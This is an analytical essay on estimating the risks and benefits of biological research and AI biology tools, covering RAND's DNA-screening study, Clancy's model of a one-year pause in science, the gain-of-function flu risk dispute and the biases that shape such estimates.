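The agreement between the British and European studies adds little confidence, because RAND adapted the British model for the European study and Richard Bruns co-authored both. Any error in the shared structure will affect both results.

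The difference between £3.50 and €6 may partly reflect the size of the two markets. A country pays the full cost of its own screening, but much of the protection goes to people in other countries because pandemics cross borders. The EU has more than six times Britain's population, so it keeps more of the benefit from its own rules. Britain also depends more on what other countries do. According to RAND's account of the British study, Britain's net benefit would be six times higher if screening improved worldwide. RAND estimates that the EU's benefits would rise by about 50% if its law led suppliers to screen orders from customers elsewhere, but excludes this gain from the €3.5 billion because the gain is uncertain.

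The Centre presented the analysis to British government officials in January 2026, but the government has not announced a law in response. When asked for the government's assessment, the minister Lord Vallance replied in February that his department was still monitoring how many suppliers and users followed its voluntary 2024 guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026).

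## A worked case: pausing all science for one year

Unlike RAND's study of one screening law, Clancy's model covers all of science. He uses it to work out whether the world would gain or lose if every scientist stopped work for a year and then carried on as before.

The pause is a thought experiment for valuing a year of science, not a proposal. Clancy needed such a value because he ran a programme at Open Philanthropy that funded reforms to make science more productive. If better methods of choosing projects made science 10% faster, it would be a year ahead after ten years. New medicines would come sooner, but so would the knowledge needed to engineer a pandemic. A funder can't limit the effects of such broad reforms to safe research.

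The figures here come from the May 2024 version of the paper. The forum post *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* summarises an earlier version, in which the estimated return on science was about three times higher. Clancy has since accounted for the decades that new technology takes to reach most of the world.

### The time of perils

Clancy assumes that small groups, or even individuals, will one day be able to design viruses deadlier than any in nature. He calls the period from then on the "time of perils", and uses the 2022 forecasting tournament to estimate that it will begin around 2037. During this period, everyone faces an extra yearly chance, *d*, of dying in an engineered pandemic. If *d* is 0.1%, about eight million more people die in an average year.

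A one-year pause in science delays the start of the dangerous period by a year. In the main model, that period lasts until past trends break in a way the model's discount rate allows for, such as when transformative AI arrives. The pause doesn't change when that break comes, so people spend up to a year less in danger.

The pause also delays progress by a year, though hardly anyone would notice for decades. Clancy estimates that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries, and that the technology takes another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. World life expectancy in 2019, for example, was about what American life expectancy had been in 1976. An engineered virus could spread worldwide within weeks, so the danger from a year of science arrives long before most of the benefits.

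### A parent's choice

Clancy introduces the calculation with a parent who knows that the time of perils will begin the day their child is born. The parent can delay it by a year only by pausing science for a year. The child and a future grandchild would each have a lifetime's wellbeing, *U*.

If science continues, the child lives through one more year of danger, with a chance *d* of dying. The child's death would also mean that the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2*dU*. The benefits of the extra science come too late for the child. They raise the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by a proportion *x* through higher income and *y* through longer life. Science is worth continuing if

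*2dU < (x + y)U*

The *U*s cancel, and the break-even value of *d* is (*x* + *y*)/2.

To estimate *x*, Clancy starts with American income per person, which grows by about 2% a year. He attributes half of that growth to technology, and estimates that a year without science would cut that half by a quarter. People would then be 0.25% poorer in every later year. On Open Philanthropy's scale, a year of healthy life is worth 2 units and a 0.25% rise in income for a year is worth about 0.0025 units. Dividing 0.0025 by 2 gives an *x* of 0.125%.

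To estimate *y*, he starts with world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.338 years annually. He credits science with about 56% of that rise, or 0.19 years, which is 0.261% of 72.8 years.

The break-even risk is therefore (0.125% + 0.261%)/2, or about 0.2% a year. If the parent also cares about a great-grandchild, three lives are at risk and two benefit, so the break-even risk rises to about 0.26%.

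The estimate of science's share of progress is partly a guess. About 26% of American patents in 2018 cited a scientific paper directly, and about 61% of those from 1975 to 2015 had at least an indirect link to one, but Clancy had to judge how much inventors in each group would slow down without a year of new science. He thinks *x* and *y* are unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two, which would put the break-even risk between 0.1% and 0.4%.

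### The full model

The full model covers the world population over many generations and discounts later effects at 2% a year. In Clancy's preferred version, further health gains become harder to achieve as people live longer. The paper's text gives a break-even risk of 0.12% for this version, but its results table gives 0.1315%.

The higher figure means more than ten million extra deaths in an average year. The Economist estimated that Covid-19 caused about ten million excess deaths in 2021. So for science to do net harm, engineered pandemics would have to kill at least as many people every year as Covid-19 did in 2021.

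The tournament's forecasts are much lower. To convert them into values of *d*, Clancy assumed that pandemics killing between 1% and 10% of humanity would kill 2% on average, and that worse ones short of extinction would kill 20%. The superforecasters' median answers imply an additional year like 2021 every 48 years, and the biosecurity experts' imply one every two and a half years. The table shows the value of a dollar spent on science under each forecast, compared with giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

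| Forecast | Added yearly risk of death | Value of a dollar spent on science |
|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0 | $69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | $68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | $48 |
| Break-even | 0.1315% | $0 |

Science keeps about 70% of its value even under the experts' forecast. The break-even risk is 3.4 times the experts' forecast and about 63 times the superforecasters'.

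These margins are less safe than they look because Clancy uses median forecasts, while expected deaths depend on the mean, which can be far higher. He does check the forecasts of the most worried tenth of superforecasters, which roughly match the median expert's. He doesn't do the same for the most worried experts because he thinks they believe the danger has already begun.

### Adding extinction

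The calculation so far assumes that humanity recovers from every pandemic. Extinction would also destroy everything that people might have had after the time of perils. The extra cost of a year of science is then roughly

*yearly chance of extinction × value of the future*

Clancy measures the future in years of present welfare, each equal to the wellbeing of today's eight billion people over 12 months. His figures imply that a year of science is worth about 11 days of present welfare if the superforecasters are right about *d*, and about eight days if the experts are.

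The two groups disagree far more about extinction than about deaths. Once the time of perils begins, the experts' answers imply a 1 in 4,375 chance of extinction each year, more than 140 times the 1 in 625,000 chance implied by the superforecasters' answers.

On the experts' figures, a pause is worthwhile if the future is worth more than about 95 years of present welfare. At that value, a 1-in-4,375 chance of losing the future is an expected loss of 95/4,375 of a year, or eight days, which equals the benefit of the science. On the superforecasters' figures, the threshold is about 19,000 years. A simpler version of the model, with larger health benefits, raises these thresholds to 472 and about 91,000 years.

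Most people who expect civilisation to survive the next few decades would probably value its future at more than 95 present years. If incomes grew by 1% a year and the population stayed constant, any discount rate below about 1.4% would give a value that high. Reaching 19,000 years would require a rate of about 0.05%. Greater wealth would raise the value, since Clancy counts a year in which everyone is ten times richer as worth about 2.2 present years.

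However, the evidence for the 95-year threshold is weak. The tournament had only 14 biosecurity experts, and the question about extinction by engineered pathogen came at the end and received less debate than the main questions. A result that could justify stopping all science for a year therefore depends on the median answer of a very small group.

### If the danger is imminent or unavoidable

The start date of the time of perils matters little. Clancy's "just in time" scenario is one in which it will begin next year unless science stops now. In the simpler version of the model, this change lowers the break-even risk from about 0.15% to 0.13%, and on the experts' forecast it lowers the return on science by 5%.

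Whether a pause can delay the danger at all matters much more. Scientists may already have published everything an attacker needs to know, and AI may soon help unskilled people use it. In this "too late" scenario, pausing science gives up better health and higher incomes without making anyone safer, so science is worth continuing however great the danger. Clancy, who notes that he is an economist and not a biologist, puts the probability of this scenario at about 50%.

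Faster science might also end the danger sooner, an argument Clancy takes from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy gave the example of a danger that starts in ten years and ends in 30, when scientists discover a cure that works against any virus. If science went twice as fast, the danger would start in five years and end in 15, so people would be exposed for ten years instead of 20.

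Science can change direction quickly. After May 2020, about 5% of new scientific papers were about Covid-19. But the mRNA vaccines drew on decades of research, and effective treatment for AIDS took many years to develop. If protection depends more on stockpiles of masks and better disease monitoring, which use existing technology, governments may need more time and gain little from faster discovery. The tournament's experts expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall after 2050, but Clancy could not tell whether they were counting on new technology or better preparation. He thinks the argument has about an even chance of being right.

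He is less hopeful that better science would make each year of the time of perils much safer. In his model the period lasts about 50 years on average, so starting it a year early adds about 2% to the total risk of extinction. To cancel that, a year of better science would have to cut the yearly risk by about 2%, but a typical year of science cuts ordinary death rates by about 0.26%.

### Clancy's conclusion and the case against it

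Clancy thinks there is only about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He gets this by multiplying a 25% chance that the experts are right about the danger, a 50% chance that the danger can still be delayed, and a 50% chance that science can't shorten it.

Clancy has several reasons for trusting the superforecasters more. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The third of participants most worried about AI also put the chance of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts killing a tenth of humanity at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% for the least worried third, which suggests general pessimism. In an older study, experts' central estimates implied about three biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, and there was apparently one. Clancy admits that this last comparison is very thin evidence.

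He concludes that funders should speed up science and reduce biological risk through separate programmes, with little attention to how they interact. He compares this to a government that cuts taxes to promote growth while subsidising renewable energy. He makes an exception for unusually dangerous research, such as gain-of-function work. Open Philanthropy adopted a similar policy, which he described to 80,000 Hours as "safe acceleration". His programme generally supported faster science but asked the biosecurity team to check its plans for serious risks.

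Even a 6.25% chance of being wrong can decide the matter if the loss is large enough. Multiplying it by the experts' 1-in-4,375 yearly chance of extinction gives a risk of 1 in 70,000. If a year of science is worth 11 days of present welfare, that risk outweighs the benefit once the future is worth more than about 2,100 years of present welfare. One critic commenting on the forum post expected space settlement to increase the population at least a hundredfold. At a hundred times its present size, humanity would produce that much welfare in 21 years.

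Clancy recognises that the 6% could dominate the result, but chooses not to do the multiplication. He regards his model as a thought experiment and distrusts its results this far outside historical experience. The multiplication also leaves out the possibility that faster science reduces the risk of extinction. He considers this just as likely, and it could offset some or all of the loss. Like Bostrom's argument, the critic's reply also relies on the assumption that humanity's value grows with the number of people.

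These are reasonable grounds for distrusting the 2,100-year threshold, but they don't show that the true threshold is higher. Clancy's case for faster science is strong if engineered pandemics would leave most people alive, but if they could cause extinction, his conclusion depends on giving little weight to a calculation that is hard to dismiss given his own probabilities.

### An update with the 2025 survey

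Clancy wrote before the Forecasting Research Institute published its 2025 survey, in which the median expert gave a 1.5% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths if AI matched top virologists. The calculation below, which neither Clancy nor the institute made, puts that forecast into his model.

The survey didn't ask how many people such an epidemic would kill on average, so the calculation has to assume a number. Ten million, the estimated toll of Covid-19 in 2021, is a convenient starting point. With a world population of eight billion, the added risk of death is

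*d = 1.5% × 10 million / 8 billion = 0.0019% a year*

This is about a seventieth of the break-even risk, and close to the superforecasters' figure from 2022. The next table shows other death tolls.

| Average deaths per epidemic | Added yearly risk of death | Share of the break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0019% | 1% |
| 20 million | 0.0038% | 3% |
| 80 million | 0.015% | 11% |
| 700 million | 0.13% | 100% |

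The average epidemic would have to kill about 700 million people for a pause to be worthwhile. If the new danger is only the increase over the survey's 0.3% baseline, the figure is closer to 900 million. The survey's question covered any epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, so the average could be that high only if there were a substantial chance of epidemics far worse than any in modern times.

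The 1.5% may be too high. Parry and colleagues later obtained a similar median forecast, 1.3%, only when they asked respondents to imagine that half the novices in a laboratory trial completed its core tasks. The respondents expected a success rate of about 7% with 2026 chatbots and 11% with 2030 chatbots. The calculation also assumes that pausing science could delay the danger, but AI has already matched the virologists, so any danger from that ability belongs in the "too late" scenario.

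The risk of extinction could still reverse the result. If the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare, a yearly extinction risk of about 0.003% would cancel the benefits of science. With a 1.5% chance of an epidemic each year, the risk would reach that level if one epidemic in 500 ended humanity. The survey contains no evidence on whether the true proportion is higher or lower.

### Why the result doesn't carry over to one AI tool

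Clancy estimates the value of an average year of all science, but restricting a biological design tool would affect only some projects. His finding that science has large benefits, and smaller harms if extinction is excluded, is therefore an imperfect argument against such a restriction. The lost research may be worth much less than average, because a laboratory that loses a little capacity will usually drop its least promising work. It could also be worth more than average if the tool makes possible a treatment that no other method would find.

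A general pause stops safe and dangerous research alike, but a restriction can target a small part of science that accounts for a disproportionate share of the risk. Suppose one tool provides 0.1% of the benefits of science but 5% of the added danger, and nobody has a substitute. Restricting it gives up a fiftieth as much benefit per unit of danger removed as a general pause does, so the break-even value of *d* falls from 0.13% to about 0.0026%. The restriction is worthwhile if the experts' forecast of 0.0385% is right, since that is well above break-even even without counting extinction, but not if the superforecasters' 0.0021% is right, since that is just below it.

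In the "too late" scenario, if scientists have already published the dangerous knowledge and only better AI is needed to use it, pausing biology achieves nothing, but restricting the AI tool might still work.

Drug design benefits patients sooner than basic science does, which favours leaving AI tools unrestricted. At Clancy's 2% discount rate, a benefit that arrives after 74 years counts for 22% of its full value, while a new drug that reaches patients in 15 years counts for 74%. Each unit of health lost by restricting drug design would therefore count more than three times as much as one lost by pausing basic science.

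By Clancy's figures and the experts' forecast, a restriction would do more good than harm if the work it stops is more than about 3.4 times as dangerous, relative to its benefits, as science in general. With the superforecasters' forecast, the threshold is about 63 times, and neither threshold is adjusted for timing. Nobody appears to have estimated how dangerous any biological design tool is, relative to its benefits, compared with science in general.

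## Why neither side has produced rigorous numbers

From 2014 to 2016, at the US government's request, scientists and a contractor tried to weigh the risks and benefits of experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible. They had better data than anyone has on AI tools, because laboratories report at least some of their accidents, but they still didn't produce a figure that both sides accepted. Nobody has made this kind of comparison for a biological design tool.

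### The flu experiments and the funding pause

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. That year, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison altered the virus so that it passed between ferrets. Both teams wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in wild viruses.

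According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended against publishing the two papers. Flu researchers then announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. Both papers were eventually published.

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. About 18 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health may have fit that description. The government wanted the risks and benefits assessed before it set a permanent policy.

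### Two estimates from the same records

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Inglesby, two public-health researchers who supported the pause, published an example of the calculation they wanted.

- American laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is 0.2% per laboratory-year.
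- Models gave a 5% to 60% chance that a worker infected with a transmissible flu virus would start a wider spread. The chance of causing a pandemic was therefore 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.
- Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and the altered virus might kill between 1% and 60% of those infected.

They concluded that each laboratory-year of this work would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. They also put the death toll of a single pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure appears to be a mistake. For a world population of seven billion, their inputs give at least 17 million deaths, and only a toll of about that size is consistent with 2,000 expected deaths. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that Michael Selgelid wrote for the government's review, repeats the 2 million figure in a passage quoted from another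 author.

Fouchier replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He started from the same accident reports and adjusted for the safeguards in his own laboratory, where ten people had access. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker far less often than once in 33 billion years.

For a laboratory of that size, Fouchier's estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table breaks the gap into its parts, calculated from the two papers.

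| Fouchier's change | Risk falls by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses, per worker | 14 | Accident reports |
| Sealed cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 3 | Studies of ordinary flu |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 | Studies of flu patients |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some studies cited |
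| Quarantine of exposed workers | 100 | Assumption about contacts |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Assumption from ferret results |

Three round numbers in Fouchier's estimate, one 10 and two 100s, together account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured the effect of the extra containment, and wrote that he assumed it was at least tenfold. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the tenfold figure "arbitrary". They estimated that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some protection twice, because many workers in the original accident reports had already been vaccinated or treated.

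Fouchier's starting rate was also less certain than it looked. None of the reported infections involved a virus, but zero events in N years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 3/N per year. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is 0.15%, just below Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.2%. Counting per worker lowered the rate further, although some people with permission to enter a laboratory seldom work there. Older NIH records, based on hours actually worked, gave about one infection per 100 full-time years, roughly 700 times Fouchier's starting rate.

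Multiplying the factors also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, drugs and quarantine can together cut the risk by at most a factor of ten, because nobody treats or isolates a worker who seems well, but Fouchier's factors for preventing infection with drugs and for quarantine multiply to 500. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of high containment believing it was harmless, so quarantine rules in the original laboratory would not have helped.

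Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories is a poor estimate of the risk at one with unusual safeguards. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that the estimate should be adjusted somewhat for those safeguards, and listed reasons their own figure might be too high. But neither side had data on how large the adjustment should be.

Fouchier argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people, which would lower the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would also reduce the benefits, because the experiments would then be a poor guide to which wild viruses threaten people. If only a quarter of the altered viruses were dangerous to humans, the risk would be a quarter as large, but health officials who relied on the results would prepare for the wrong virus three times out of four.

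### The Gryphon assessment

In 2015 the NIH gave the consultancy Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract for the full assessment. The draft was 1,001 pages long, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Outsiders had little time to check it. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, says he had less than a month, so he examined only the chapter on accidents.

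The NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but Gryphon could mostly give only relative risk, meaning how much more dangerous an altered virus is than a natural one. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, attribute this to missing data. Human error dominated the risk. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the fan was to fail. Yet they found only one set of measurements of human error from biological workplaces, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians. For everything else they used error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

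Comparing two viruses in the same laboratory avoids much of this uncertainty, because a worker is as likely to drop a tube of one as of the other. For example, Gryphon found that a seasonal flu virus altered to evade existing immunity was two to three times as likely as the unaltered virus to escape local control and might kill ten times as many people, making the risk 20 to 30 times as high. This is a good reason to require more safeguards, but it doesn't settle whether the experiment is worth doing, because the original risk may be so small that it is still negligible after a 30-fold increase.

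The choice of comparison also changed the findings. Gryphon first measured altered viruses against the 1918 pandemic strain. When the analysts allowed for immunity from the 2009 pandemic, the 1957 strain became the most dangerous natural one. With that strain as the baseline, extra transmissibility added little risk. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, a presentation of the results, Casagrande (2016) called any such comparison arbitrary unless the government first decided how much risk it would accept.

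To avoid guessing what criminals would do, Gryphon calculated how often theft or sabotage would have to happen to pose as much risk as accidents. The risks would be equal if someone covertly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years.

Gryphon assessed the benefits qualitatively. Casagrande listed five kinds of flu experiment with "critical" benefits, including those that make viruses more transmissible or more virulent, but didn't estimate the benefits of any of them in lives or years. The government therefore couldn't subtract the risk from the benefit, because it had a ratio for the risk but no number for the benefit.

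Other analysts still used the report for absolute estimates. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took from it a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident with this research in the United States would cause a pandemic. They doubled this to include misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research is American. The result, 0.016% to 0.8%, has the same fifty-fold range as the original but appears to cover the whole world and every cause.

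### What the government decided

The NSABB's May 2016 recommendations included a national database of laboratory accidents and near misses. The White House guidance that followed in January 2017 did not address the missing data, according to Ritterson and Casagrande. The government lifted the pause that December and went back to reviewing the riskiest proposals one at a time.

An executive order in May 2025 again suspended federally funded work of this kind, and the White House replaced the earlier rules in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for seven kinds of experiment, including those that make a pathogen more transmissible. The stated reason is that in "clear cases" the potential benefits do not outweigh the potential risks, but the document contains no estimate of either.

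Researchers whose work might fall into a banned category must write a risk-benefit assessment with their institution, and an independent board then advises the funder. The policy asks whether experts would expect a dangerous result with "non-trivial likelihood" but sets no numerical limit. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Forty projects suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, remain on hold. The microbiologists' society ASM told reporters that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

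The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House chose to monitor AI in biology instead of barring funds for it.

### Why the risks lack numbers

Pandemics caused by people are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability by counting them. Showing with 95% confidence that a laboratory's yearly chance of causing one is below one in a million would take three million laboratory-years without such a pandemic. The United States had 1,362 laboratories at biosafety level 3 in 2008, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. That many laboratories would need about 2,200 years to accumulate three million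 laboratory-years.

Near misses are more common than accidents and could provide data sooner. After an airliner crashed near Washington in 1974 and killed 92 people, investigators learned that another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier. The government then set up a reporting system that didn't punish people who admitted mistakes. Accident rates have since fallen by about two-thirds, though other improvements must have helped. Ritterson and Casagrande want a similar system for laboratories, along with basic research on human error. They argue that $5 million a year, about a thousandth of the budget of the NIH's infectious-disease institute, would achieve a lot.

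Much of the evidence on deliberate threats is secret. Intelligence agencies may know of groups that have sought biological weapons, but can't say so without revealing how they know. Laboratories also leave accidents unreported, partly because they fear bad press and partly because there is no standard definition of what they should report.

Some of the analysis is dangerous to publish. A convincing estimate of the risk of misuse would set out each step of an attack and how likely it is to fail, which an attacker would want to know. Analysts leave out these details, so outsiders cannot check the overall estimate.

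Righetti's model is detailed, but its result depends mostly on a guess about the share of capable people who would attempt an attack. RAND's study of DNA screening is a partial exception to the lack of numbers because it estimates both costs and benefits in euros, but its result depends mostly on the chance of a pandemic. The possibility of rare but extreme outcomes adds to the uncertainty.

### Why the benefits lack numbers

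Many tools can contribute to a single discovery. A new antivenom might depend on a protein database, a structure predictor, a design tool and a chatbot that fixed the code. If the project would have failed had any one of them been missing, each of the four developers can truthfully claim credit for the whole antivenom, and adding up their claims would count it four times.

An analyst can also count the same discovery more than once in a single total. The antivenom might appear as working hours saved, a rise in the company's value, and extra years of life for patients. But much of that rise comes from what patients or governments will pay for those years, and the saved hours matter mainly because they make the treatment available sooner or at a lower price.

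The health gains from a design tool released today will mostly appear years later, after newer tools have replaced it. Projects that never begin leave even less evidence. When a government suspends grants, it has a list of what it stopped, such as the 18 possible projects in 2014 or the 40 in 2025, but there is no such list of projects that biologists don't start because a chatbot refuses to discuss toxins.

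A count of successes would still overstate what the research added. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the research should be compared with what the same money would achieve elsewhere, for example in vaccine development or disease surveillance. They added that unexpected discoveries are no reason to favour one line of research, since the alternatives could produce them too. This standard is fair, but it makes the analysis harder because the benefits of the alternatives must also be estimated.

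### Who gains from which number

Fouchier disclosed that the European Union and the NIH funded his own work on flu transmission, so a high estimate of the risk could have ended his research. Lipsitch and Inglesby did not depend on such experiments, but they had publicly supported the pause, and a low estimate would have embarrassed them. Both wanted assessors with no personal stake, who are hard to find because the people who know how a laboratory's safeguards work usually work there. The NIH funded both the disputed experiments and their assessment.

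Similar interests affect estimates for AI tools. Developers benefit when customers think their models are powerful and regulators think they are safe. A large developer may also welcome costly rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Biosecurity institutes find it easier to raise money when the danger looks serious, and research funders want their grants to have high returns. Some funders have interests on both sides, as Open Philanthropy did when it supported both faster science and biosecurity.

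An analyst can bias an estimate without being dishonest. If the estimate is the product of seven uncertain inputs, and the analyst, when in doubt, shifts each one by a factor of two toward the conclusion they prefer, the result shifts by a factor of 128.

The people with the best data often have the least to gain from sharing it, so their stronger incentive may be to publish no number at all. A developer who estimated that a model would cause 50 expected deaths a year would invite lawsuits, even if the model saved far more people. An official who declared a one-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic acceptable would take the blame if one happened. A laboratory that reports every spill looks less safe than one that reports nothing.

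### Whether a bad number is worse than none

Critics of quantification argue that a precise figure hides ignorance. Fouchier's estimate of "once in 33 billion years" sounds like a measurement, but it leaves out the possibility that the calculation is wrong. If there were a one in 10,000 chance that Fouchier overlooked a way for the virus to escape, and that route carried a 0.01% yearly risk of a pandemic (the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range), the possible oversight would add a risk of one in 100 million a year, more than 300 times his estimate.

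People also tend to repeat weak figures without their caveats. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked readers to challenge and modify their numbers, but a newspaper has room for "1.4 million deaths" and not for five reasons why it may be too high. If an analyst can quantify only the risk, readers may ignore the benefits.

A decision to allow or ban an experiment implies at most a limit on the chance of an escape, although the usual reply is that every decision implies a number. Suppose an experiment would save 100 lives a year on average, and an escaped virus would kill 17 million people. A government that compares only deaths should ban the experiment if the yearly chance of escape is above about 1 in 170,000, and allow it if the chance is lower. Officials who refuse to estimate the chance still have to choose, and their choice treats it as above or below that threshold, but doesn't show how far from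 the threshold they think it is. They may also have reasons other than expected deaths, such as that the people at risk never agreed to the risk.

The flu dispute supports making estimates, even poor ones. Because Fouchier wrote down each factor, Lipsitch and Inglesby could identify the ones they rejected and say why. If one side had called the risk "serious" and the other "negligible", a third party would have had nothing to check. Ritterson and Casagrande found that the lack of absolute numbers left people arguing about how much risk was acceptable, which distracted them from the policy. But the critics are right about presentation, and an analyst should publish the range and identify the guesses instead of reducing the result to one impressive figure.

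### Five questions to ask about any figure

- What is the baseline? "Thirty times the risk" means little without the starting risk, and "ten times faster" means little without the next best tool.
- What event does the figure describe? The definition should give the size, the cause and the period, and the probability and the harm should refer to the same event.
- How much of the total would the tool or restriction change? The whole risk of a pandemic, or the whole value of a drug, is almost never the right amount.
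- Where did the most influential input come from? It may be a measurement, a survey or the analyst's own guess. If halving or doubling it reverses the conclusion, the other inputs hardly matter.
- Who paid for the estimate, and what would they have lost if it had come out the other way? An interested funder is a reason to check the inputs, not to reject the result.

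## Checking for biases that favour each side

People with nothing to gain from an estimate can still bias it through ordinary habits of judgement, which psychologists have studied in experiments. These experiments can't prove that a particular analysis is biased, but reviewers can use them to decide which errors to look for. Other researchers have failed to replicate some of the best-known results, so the fact that a bias is well known isn't enough reason to adjust an estimate.

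### Liking or disliking the technology

People who like a technology tend to judge its benefits high and its risks low, and people who dislike it do the reverse. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, explain this with the "affect heuristic", a mental shortcut in which people base both judgements on their overall feeling about the technology. They argue that actual risks and benefits tend to rise together, because society rarely permits something that is both dangerous and useless.

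In their first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had only five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between the risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others, as one would expect if people rely more on feeling when they have little time to think.

In the second experiment, 213 American students read short texts about either the risks or the benefits of three technologies. After a text about the good safety record of nuclear power, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.5 to 6.6 out of 10. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.3 to 6.0, although the text did not mention benefits.

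*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this second experiment with 1,552 British and American adults. The table shows how much each text about risk changed people's judgement of benefit, and how much each text about benefit changed their judgement of risk, on a ten-point scale.

| Subject of the text | Change in the other judgement |
|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls by 1.0 |
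| Low risk | Benefit rises by 0.7 |
| High benefit | Risk falls by 0.6 |
| Low benefit | Risk falls by 0.1 |

The pattern held except for the last kind of text, which barely affected judgements of risk. Efendic and colleagues caution that neither experiment proves feelings are the cause. For example, people may take "risky" to mean "bad".

The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 84% of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of American adults. The experts know more about AI, but they have also chosen to work on it. Forecasts of biological risk vary even more. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the forecasts in the highest quarter were at least 200 times those in the lowest. General attitudes may explain some of this difference, as Clancy suspected they did for the most worried participants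 in the 2022 tournament.

A reader can check an analysis for bias towards one side by listing its uncertain inputs and noting which side each chosen value favours, compared with the middle of that input's plausible range. If seven independent inputs were equally likely to favour either side, all seven would favour the same side in one analysis out of 64, on average. The analyst may have good reasons for choosing values that all favour one side, but should be able to give them for each input.

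### Dread, and when it is reasonable

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic compared how experts and the public ranked the risks of 30 hazards. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous, while risk experts ranked it 20th and put motor vehicles first. The experts' judgements closely followed annual deaths, but the public's depended heavily on dread and unfamiliarity. People feel dread about hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and catastrophic. Unfamiliarity is greatest for new hazards with delayed or invisible effects. DNA technology scored high on both.

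In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated an earlier study of these hazards with 75 Americans (*What makes risk acceptable*, 2016). The ranking of the risks had hardly changed since 1978, but dread had become more influential. Participants gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill far more people.

Dread can cause harm by leading people to choose a more dangerous alternative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argue that the United States overreacted to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. According to Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011), they say the country stopped building new nuclear plants for 30 years, and the coal plants it built instead probably caused many more health problems.

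But dread can be reasonable. Slovic thought the public's idea of risk was richer than the experts' and included legitimate concerns that a count of deaths leaves out. In the 2013 study, people dreaded a hazard more if they thought its accidents were likely to be fatal (correlation 0.75) or to kill many people at once (0.68). If hazards are ranked by past deaths, a catastrophe that has never happened comes last, however likely it is. People who dread an engineered pandemic may therefore be responding to a tail risk that the historical record misses. They may also object that the harm would be irreversible and that the victims never agreed to the risk.

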